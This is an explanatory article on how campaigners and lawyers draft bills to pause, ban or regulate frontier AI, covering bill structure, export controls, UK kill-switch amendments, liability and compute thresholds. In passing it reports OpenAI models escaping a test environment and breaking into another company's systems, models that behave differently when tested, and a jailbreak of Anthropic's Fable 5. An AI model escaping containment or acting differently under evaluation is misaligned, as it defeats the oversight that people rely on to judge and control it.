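# Drafting AI policy texts: how activists and lawyers write proposals for pausing or regulating frontier AI

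## What are these drafts, and who writes them?

Draft AI laws are proposed legal texts that would regulate, slow or stop the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Legislators and their staff write some of them. Campaign groups, research institutes and private lawyers write others, then look for a legislator to introduce them. In the United Kingdom, the non-profit ControlAI wrote a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of AI data centres. California legislators opened their new session on 7 December 2026 with a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark'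 AI bills* (2026).

### The AI in question

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training by processing huge amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the models that qualify change as new ones are released. In early 2023 the term meant OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken.

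A statute must define precisely which models it covers, and many drafters do this with a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new California bills, one of them, AB 1, sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks, but it has no settled legal definition. ControlAI's campaign page, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, describes systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The group's bill replaces that description with a test a court could at least try to apply: whether a system could seriously damage national security through its ability to neutralise or get round the government, the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services. The bill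 sets no threshold for intelligence.

### The parts of a bill

Bills on any subject have the same basic parts, though the order varies a little. Killion (2022), in *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide for the US Congress, explains how much weight courts give to each part. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* and the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Sanders bill, both illustrate most of these parts.

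The title comes first. A short title names the bill, and a long title states what it does. The long title of ControlAI's bill says it would prohibit superintelligence and set up monitoring powers, and adds "for connected purposes". At Westminster, the clauses must stay within the scope of the titles, so a careless title can prevent the drafter from adding a clause later. In the US, Killion explains, a title can help a court interpret an unclear provision but will generally not override plain words.

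Many US bills then list findings, which record the facts and opinions on which Congress relies. In the Sanders bill, they fill nearly two of the five pages with remarks by Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and others. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), published by the House's drafting office, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, describes findings as "generally unnecessary", though they may help to establish Congress's power over an activity, for instance by showing its effect on interstate commerce. The Sanders findings make the political case for the bill but do little for its legal defence, since they never mention interstate commerce.

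Definitions fix what a word means wherever the bill uses it, even if that differs from everyday usage. Under the Sanders bill, a site can count as an AI data centre if its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or server racks that draw a very large amount of power. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel reminds drafters that "means" closes a list and "includes" leaves it open. Using "includes" in an AI bill leaves room for techniques that nobody has invented yet, but gives companies less certainty about what the bill covers.

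The prohibitions or duties come next, and they change what people may do. ControlAI's main prohibition makes it a crime to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system. California's SB 27 would create a duty for large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

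A bill names a regulator to administer its rules. ControlAI chose the Home Secretary, and SB 27 designates the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

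Killion warns that a prohibition may not curtail anything without an enforcement mechanism. Under ControlAI's bill, inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI system without the company's staff watching. An individual who developed superintelligence would face up to life in prison, and a company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Sanders bill has much weaker enforcement provisions. It lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and conduct inspections, but it sets no fine or prison term for a company that builds anyway. The closest it comes to a penalty is a power to make future permits depend on compliance.

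Commencement is the date on which a law starts to apply. ControlAI's bill would commence three months after Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, whereas a US federal law takes effect on the day of enactment unless its text says otherwise. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Emergency orders under ControlAI's bill would lapse after at most six months unless the minister reviewed them and gave Parliament reasons for renewal. The Sanders moratorium has no sunset clause and would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it.

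US bills often also include a preemption clause and a severability clause. The preemption clause determines whether the federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The severability clause is meant to keep the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

### Kinds of text

A "proposal to ban superintelligence" may be any of several kinds of document, most of which have no legal force.

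| Text | Legal effect | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | None | Its authors; signatories take it or leave it |
| Policy proposal | None | The organisation that publishes it |
| Model legislation | None until a legislator introduces it and the legislature passes it | The outside authors, until a legislator adapts it |
| Discussion draft | None | The lawmakers who publish it and collect comments |
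| Introduced bill | None until it completes every stage | The sponsor at first, then committees and both chambers |
| Amendment | Alters another bill if a vote carries it, and becomes law only with that bill | The member who tables it, then the chamber |
| Treaty text | Binds the states that join, once in force | The negotiating governments |

Drafters reuse wording from other kinds of documents. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business figures signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three years later, the Sanders bill included that passage in its findings.

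Model legislation is written to be reused. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published a complete Responsible AI Act in April 2025, with a section-by-section explainer and a cost estimate. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) invites congressional offices to use all or any part of the act.

Parts of a discussion draft can also become separate bills. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft in June 2026 to gather comments before formal introduction. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it ran to 269 pages and that the proposed preemption had already brought Trahan considerable pushback. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight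 bill introduced in House*, describes a stand-alone bill of July 2026 that took over the draft's proposals for audits and transparency reports. The full act was still a draft in December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

At Westminster, an MP who is not a minister can introduce a bill, known as a private member's bill, with only a short and a long title. The full text can come later, and the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) notes that some such bills are never printed. An amendment to a government bill has an advantage, because that bill already has time for debate. ControlAI also took this route, with a cross-party "kill switch" amendment that *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* dates to March 2026. Sobel argued for the amendment in an article that ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* cites.

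"Amendment" can also mean a bill that revises a law already in force. California's AB 1, for example, would toughen the state's frontier AI statute, SB 53, and so would inherit that law's structure.

### Who does the writing

A campaign group begins with an aim. ControlAI, for example, plans to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors (the capabilities, resources and lines of research that could lead to it), then persuade lawmakers, officials and journalists to take a stance on them. No court could enforce an aim such as "Ban the deliberate development of superintelligence" as it stands. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel lists what a drafter has to settle first: whom the rule covers, who administers it, what happens to people who ignore it, when it starts, and which existing laws it conflicts with.

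Specialist lawyers turn the answers into clauses. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with supporting the drafting. According to its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI presented the text to the Prime Minister's office and offered it to any MP or peer willing to "field it". The wording seems to have carried over into the introduced bill, since the definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes from that bill matches ControlAI's draft almost word for word.

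In Washington, a proposal usually also passes through a government drafting office. The Senate's is the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which has about 30 attorneys according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*. The office is nonpartisan, keeps requests confidential, makes no policy and deals with the public only through senators. A campaign group therefore cannot commission a draft from it, but a friendly senator can send in the group's own draft. The office's archived *Services* page lists among its tasks reviewing drafts by executive agencies "and others" and making any revisions that technical sufficiency requires. Its *Legislative Drafting* also lists fitting a proposal into existing law and identifying constitutional problems.

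Markings on the Sanders bill indicate that the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel handled the text right up to introduction. The copy on the senator's website has "Senate Legislative Counsel" at the head of each page, the file number ELT26209, and a time stamp of 6:11 p.m. on 24 March 2026. Sanders introduced the bill the next day, and the electronic file of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) as introduced contains the same number. The markings don't show who wrote the first version. Interest groups may supply language at any point in a bill's life, as Killion observes, and the office's confidentiality makes their share hard to trace.

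British backbenchers get less help. According to the Hansard Society, 20 of them win debating time in a yearly ballot and get drafting help from the House of Commons' Public Bill Office. The top ten may also claim £200 towards the cost of drafting, a sum unchanged since 1971. The government's own drafters may refine a private member's bill if ministers support it, according to a Cabinet Office answer on Parallel Parliament. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers do not support Sobel's bill.

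The outside lawyer therefore matters more in London, where fewer people can catch a mistake before the bill is printed. ControlAI's published draft contains at least one. Its penalty for ignoring the required safety precautions applies to "an offence under section 13(7)", but section 13(7) requires a minister to review an assessment, and the offence is in section 13(9). Read literally, the penalty applies to no offence. An official drafter would probably have caught the mistake quickly.

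Outside groups have a more visible role in California. Data Governance Signal reports that two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring SB 27 alongside the state's attorney general.

### What the drafts would do

The mildest drafts impose transparency duties on companies, such as publishing safety plans and reporting dangerous incidents. Supporters argue that officials cannot respond to risks they don't know about. Critics usually object that a company can disclose a danger and continue anyway.

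Licensing would require companies to get permission before training or releasing a powerful model, which ControlAI defends as standard practice in high-risk industries. Opponents reply that small firms can't afford the approval process as large ones can, so the rules end up protecting the companies they were meant to restrain.

A slowdown leaves research legal but limits its pace, for example by capping the share of computing power a company may use for it. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 because he thinks AI capable of rapidly improving itself could be less than a year away. A year earlier, he would not have supported it for fear that officials would apply such limits badly or too aggressively. That risk remains the main argument against such limits.

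A pause stops specified work for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders supports one because, according to a September 2026 statement from his office, AI company leaders admit they do not fully understand a technology that is escaping their control. The standard objection is that rivals would keep going, and the findings in Sanders's data centre bill record that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too.

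A ban has no built-in end. Sobel told Parliament that a ban is necessary because nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. The strongest drafting objection is that the law must describe a system that nobody has built yet, and a loose description could criminalize useful research.

### The main texts by date

- March 2023: "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter for a six-month pause.
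- April 2025: Responsible AI Act, model legislation from the Center for AI Policy.
- September 2025: SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, enacted.
- March 2026: "kill switch" amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- 25 March 2026: Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a US Senate bill from Sanders.
- 4 June 2026: Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan.
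- 23 July 2026: AI Kill Switch Act, a US House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran.
- 3 September 2026: Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar before they released its text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted.
- 8 September 2026: Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, Sobel's private member's bill.
- 7 December 2026: California's AB 1 (outside evaluators and stricter enforcement), SB 27 (a slowdown) and SB 11 (a moratorium).

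## Which legal instruments can stop or slow AI development?

Campaigners mostly write bills, but officials can sometimes act much faster without one. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The department lifted the restriction eighteen days later.

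The choice of instrument determines whom campaigners must persuade, how soon a halt could begin, what it could cover and how easily someone could reverse it. The table describes US practice except where it mentions the UK.

| Instrument | Who can start it | How fast it acts | What it can halt | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | A legislator | Months or years; days in a crisis | Almost anything, including training | Repeal; in the US, also a court ruling |
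| Amendment to a moving bill | A member of either chamber | As fast as the host bill | Whatever the rules on relevance let the member add | A later vote on the same bill, then as for a statute |
| Rules under existing powers | An agency or minister | At once for urgent rules; otherwise a year or more | Only what the parent statute covers | A new rule, a court or the legislature |
| Executive order | The president | The same day | Companies' conduct only where existing law already gives the president power over it | Any later president, or a court |
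| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Hours, by letter | Sales abroad and transfers to foreigners | The department, a court or Congress |
| Emergency powers | The president; ministers in the UK | The same day | In the US, mainly dealings with a foreign connection | Expiry, the legislature or a court |
| Licensing | A legislature, which then needs a regulator | Years to set up | Training or release, until the regulator approves | Repeal or a court ruling |
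| Civil liability | Anyone who suffers harm | Years for a lawsuit; sooner for its effect on incentives | Usually nothing directly | A statute granting immunity |
| Procurement conditions | A government buyer | The next contract | Sales to that buyer | New contract terms or a court |
| State law | A state legislator | Months | Conduct within the state's reach | Repeal, a court or federal preemption |
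| Ballot measure | Citizens who collect enough signatures | The next suitable election | The same as state law | Another vote, a court or federal preemption |
| Treaty | National governments | Usually years | Whatever the parties agree to | Withdrawal |

### What the instruments can reach

A drafter who wants to ban the training of a model outright will usually need a statute, because legislators wrote most of the older powers for other purposes. Most bills fail. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). In the EU, only the Commission can formally propose most laws, so campaigners have to start with its officials.

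An amendment to a bill already under debate can change just a few words. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Neville-Jones to replace "capable of having" with "likely to have" in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so that fewer events would count as incidents. Two other peers proposed adding "an AI product or service" to a definition to find out whether the definition already covered generative AI. This is called a probing amendment, and it can succeed without passing if a minister responds by explaining what the bill means.

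Agencies can also write binding rules under existing statutes. In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It may slow AI development in those countries, but it does not slow development in the United States.

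Executive orders are the easiest instrument to reverse. President Biden's order required frontier laboratories to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*).

Procurement can do less to slow AI development than campaigners sometimes hope. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier and tried to label it a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. Anthropic went to court, and it still released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

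States can pass laws while Congress is deadlocked, but the federal government may challenge them in court. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force on AI litigation, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

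About half of US states let citizens put a law on the ballot. In California, a proposed statute needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. If it passes, legislators generally can't amend it without voter approval unless the measure allows it. That protects a ban from lobbying after the vote, but it would also make an outdated compute threshold hard to correct, so a careful drafter would include a power to update it.

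### The letter to Anthropic

US export controls cover "technology" as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A new control would normally go through public rulemaking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the bureau can skip that step by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. The bureau has already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

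In the June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

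A tester had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Fable, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

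Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Miami Herald cites an export control expert who believes the department had never used that power before. The other was a regulation against exports that risk helping foreign military intelligence. It covers particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against all foreigners.

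The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power.

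The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by questioning it many times, access looks more like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by analogy to compiled code, which the deemed export rule exempts even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could qualify as controlled technology. The letter, however, covered the models as a whole.

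Emergency sanctions powers would have been no easier to use. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings that have a foreign connection after declaring a national emergency, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials". The Harvard essay describes this as a serious obstacle because a model's answers arguably count as such materials.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Three days later Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the Mythos 5 restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, which records Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*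 (2026) reports that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review. Access returned the next day.

The letter never stopped Anthropic from training new models. It affected research indirectly, and possibly counterproductively, by locking out foreign employees whom the company might have needed to fix the flaw. A similar letter could not recall a model whose weights are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

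### The executive order of the same month

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much gentler executive order. It gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before releasing a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Developers could give officials up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners received the model. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The National Security Agency would run classified tests.

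The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the June letter a stark contradiction of that promise. The letter did contradict it politically, but the disclaimer legally limits only what its own section authorises, and Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute. To prevent this, the order would have had to forbid agencies from using any of their powers to require approval, and a president could revoke that ban too.

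In practice, the letter gave companies a strong reason to volunteer. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the order's process. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a commentator at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had described the result as involuntary licensing, much the same conclusion the Center for American Progress reached.

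The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

### The British kill switch

Four days after the letter to Anthropic, MPs debated the "kill switch" amendment, which would have given British ministers their own shutdown power. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited the loss of Fable 5 as a warning about dependence on American suppliers, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). ControlAI worked on the amendment with Sobel, and eleven other MPs signed it, from Labour, the Conservatives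 and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) provides that regulations "may confer" on the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they run. Passing the amendment would not have created these powers by itself, because ministers would first have had to make the regulations, and the word "may" would have let them choose not to.

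The minister could give an order only with reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions held:

- a security or operational failure had affected an important computer network;
- an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre had caused it or contributed to it;
- the failure posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

This is narrower than Sobel's description. He told the Commons that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and would apply "where there is sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). But under the clause, the failure must already have happened. "Used or deployed" also means that the system must be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential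 services, so a dangerous model still in training would normally not be covered.

Other parts of the clause do apply to training, and would require data centres used for it to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Breaking those rules would be an offence, and ministers could give themselves the power to close the premises. They could then close a training site for lacking shutdown equipment, but not because of the model being trained there.

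ControlAI argues that the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence, but the amendment doesn't say what the word means. The passage in question describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", and adds that these include systems "described as 'superintelligent AI'", which makes superintelligence one example of a wider group. The passage appears only at the end, in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an emergency, and no prohibition or shutdown power depends on it.

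The safeguards are more carefully drafted. After ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If the minister closed an operator's premises for breaking the rules, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation. Oddly, the clause doesn't expressly give that right to an operator who receives an emergency shutdown order.

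The Commons did not add the amendment to the bill. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the House of Lords to take it up. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers there, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that dangerous models would remain available abroad or developers would build them elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

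That is a good objection to relying on a kill switch alone. It is weaker against the amendment's main use, because shutting down a British data centre could still stop an attack running from inside it. Ministers already have broad emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but regulations made during a crisis can't supply equipment that nobody has installed.

Ministers had turned down a power to shut down AI in the UK. In October the government proposed its own amendment to help it investigate AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a new government clause from the same month that would allow officials to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

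### Liability

Civil liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, in the hope that this prospect will make the developer more careful beforehand. It does not forbid any activity, and it needs no compute threshold or definition of superintelligence. It also leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who usually knows the model best.

Liability gives companies a reason to take precautions, but the incentive can fail when the possible damage exceeds what they can pay. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that people are negligent if they omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and that a $50 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company that expected to pay all of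 it would buy the safeguard. But a company with only $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million and skipping the safeguard is cheaper.

Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount that insurers are willing to cover. Strict liability would address a separate problem by removing the victim's need to prove that the developer was careless. Ordinary negligence law requires that proof, which is difficult to provide when nobody agrees on what careful development of a frontier model looks like. Under strict liability, the victim still has to show that the model caused the harm.

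Liability also deals poorly with near misses. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A victim of such a break-in can sue for its losses, but these may be tiny compared with the danger the incident revealed. A catastrophe that killed most people would leave few claimants and no working courts. Liability can therefore only supplement direct regulation for risks on that scale.

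Curl and Rozenshtein warn that unclear liability rules, like excessive restrictions on content, could make models refuse legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. A drafter can reduce that risk by specifying which harms create liability and who pays for them.

### An old power or a new law?

The main argument for using an existing power is that it is faster than passing a new law. If a released model can help attackers break into hospitals or power grids, waiting for Congress could be reckless. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending at the end of June, five months after the House passed it. Mayer Brown points out that a hasty directive need not be final, since the bureau could later publish technical criteria that apply to every developer. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". In October, the Pentagon official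 Emil Michael was still recommending export controls as a way to keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

The case for a new law is that it can set out in advance when the government may act and when it must stop. Six days after the June letter, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the control, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the notice and consultation process in the 2018 act. A well-drafted statute would already have settled most of these questions.

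Without such limits, officials can also favour their allies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The think tank accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

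Campaigners for a pause have another reason to prefer a statute, which is that officials who impose a halt by letter can end it the same way, on terms they negotiate in private. A halt in one place is also hard to sustain while similar models remain available elsewhere, as *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues about the Anthropic case.

Legislators can get some of the speed of an existing power by passing an emergency power before they need it. The statute would let officials act within hours, then require them to publish their reasons, defend the order in court, and either renew it or let it lapse. Sobel's amendment had several of these features but set no expiry date for a shutdown order. It would also have worked only if ministers had made the regulations and data centres had installed the equipment before the emergency began.

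## How do drafts define the AI they would stop?

Drafters mainly define which AI a law covers by the computing power used to train a model, the size of its developer, what the model can do, what harm it could cause, or whether it has a precursor, such as a skill that could lead to superintelligence. Many texts combine these tests. S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, uses a compute threshold for its pause, tests of capability and harm for its ban, and a list of precursors.

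| Test | What someone must prove | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations, from the developer's records or the chips' running time | Large training runs, even before they finish | Small models with dangerous skills; gains made after training |
| Developer size or spending | Revenue or costs, from the company's accounts | Companies that can afford to comply | Rich start-ups with little revenue, if the test is revenue |
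| Measured capability | A result on an agreed test | Able models of any size | Skills outside the test; models that don't exist yet |
| Potential harm | That the system could cause the harm, usually through expert witnesses | Dangerous systems, however developers built them | Dangers that nobody has foreseen |
| Precursors | That a system has a listed trait, or a project a listed aim | Early steps towards superintelligence | Routes to superintelligence that the list leaves out |

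Size tests mostly protect small firms. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Great American AI Act draft likewise defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" separately, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. But a revenue test would miss a new laboratory, which can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used spending instead and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and also passed a compute threshold.

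Capability tests measure something closer to what worries campaigners, but they cannot be run until a model exists, so a law that forbids training a capable model has to rely on a forecast. Developers may also avoid running a test that could bring them under the law, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Harm tests can be very broad. S. 2938, a US Senate bill from 2025, defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, serious erosion of civil liberties or markets, and "scheming behavior", according to a summary on Congress Docket. An engineer could check a log for an attack on a power grid, but economists would probably disagree about whether markets had been seriously eroded.

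A drafter can also decide who bears the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove that a system meets the definition, which is hard when the developer holds most of the evidence. The EU's AI Act eases this problem outside the criminal law by presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", though the developer can argue that it doesn't. Under a criminal offence in ControlAI's draft, the court must presume a substantial risk that someone's work could lead to superintelligence if that work has materially improved a precursor skill.

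### Counting operations

For most language models, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

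Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under a 10^25 line. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the total doubles to 1.8 × 10^25 and the law applies. The developer of the larger model could get back under the line by training on only 8 trillion tokens, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24, but the model would be somewhat worse.

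A model's total parameter count can mislead, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion for each token would need just 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens.

An inspector can check the developer's figure from the hardware. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of full speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The inspector needs to know how many chips ran and for how long, but doesn't need to see the model.

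The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start, so they know whether the law will apply. Academics and small companies can usually tell at once that it won't. Compute also tracks ability reasonably well among models built at the same time with similar methods, and large clusters of chips are hard to hide.

The usual objection to compute thresholds is that compute measures effort and is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data may be more useful to a terrorist than a large one trained to write advertisements. Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

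Drafters also disagree about how high to set the training-compute threshold. S. 2938 sets it at 10^26 FLOP. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that S. 5493 would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the pause would cover new models trained with about half as much compute. Supporters could fairly answer that developers can now build much more capable models with the same compute.

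### Why a fixed line weakens

A compute threshold written into a statute also goes out of date. If better algorithms and data halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, matching the abilities of the 200-billion-parameter model would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP this year, 9 × 10^24 next year and 4.5 × 10^24 the year after. A developer could then lawfully build next year the equivalent of a model that the law stopped this year.

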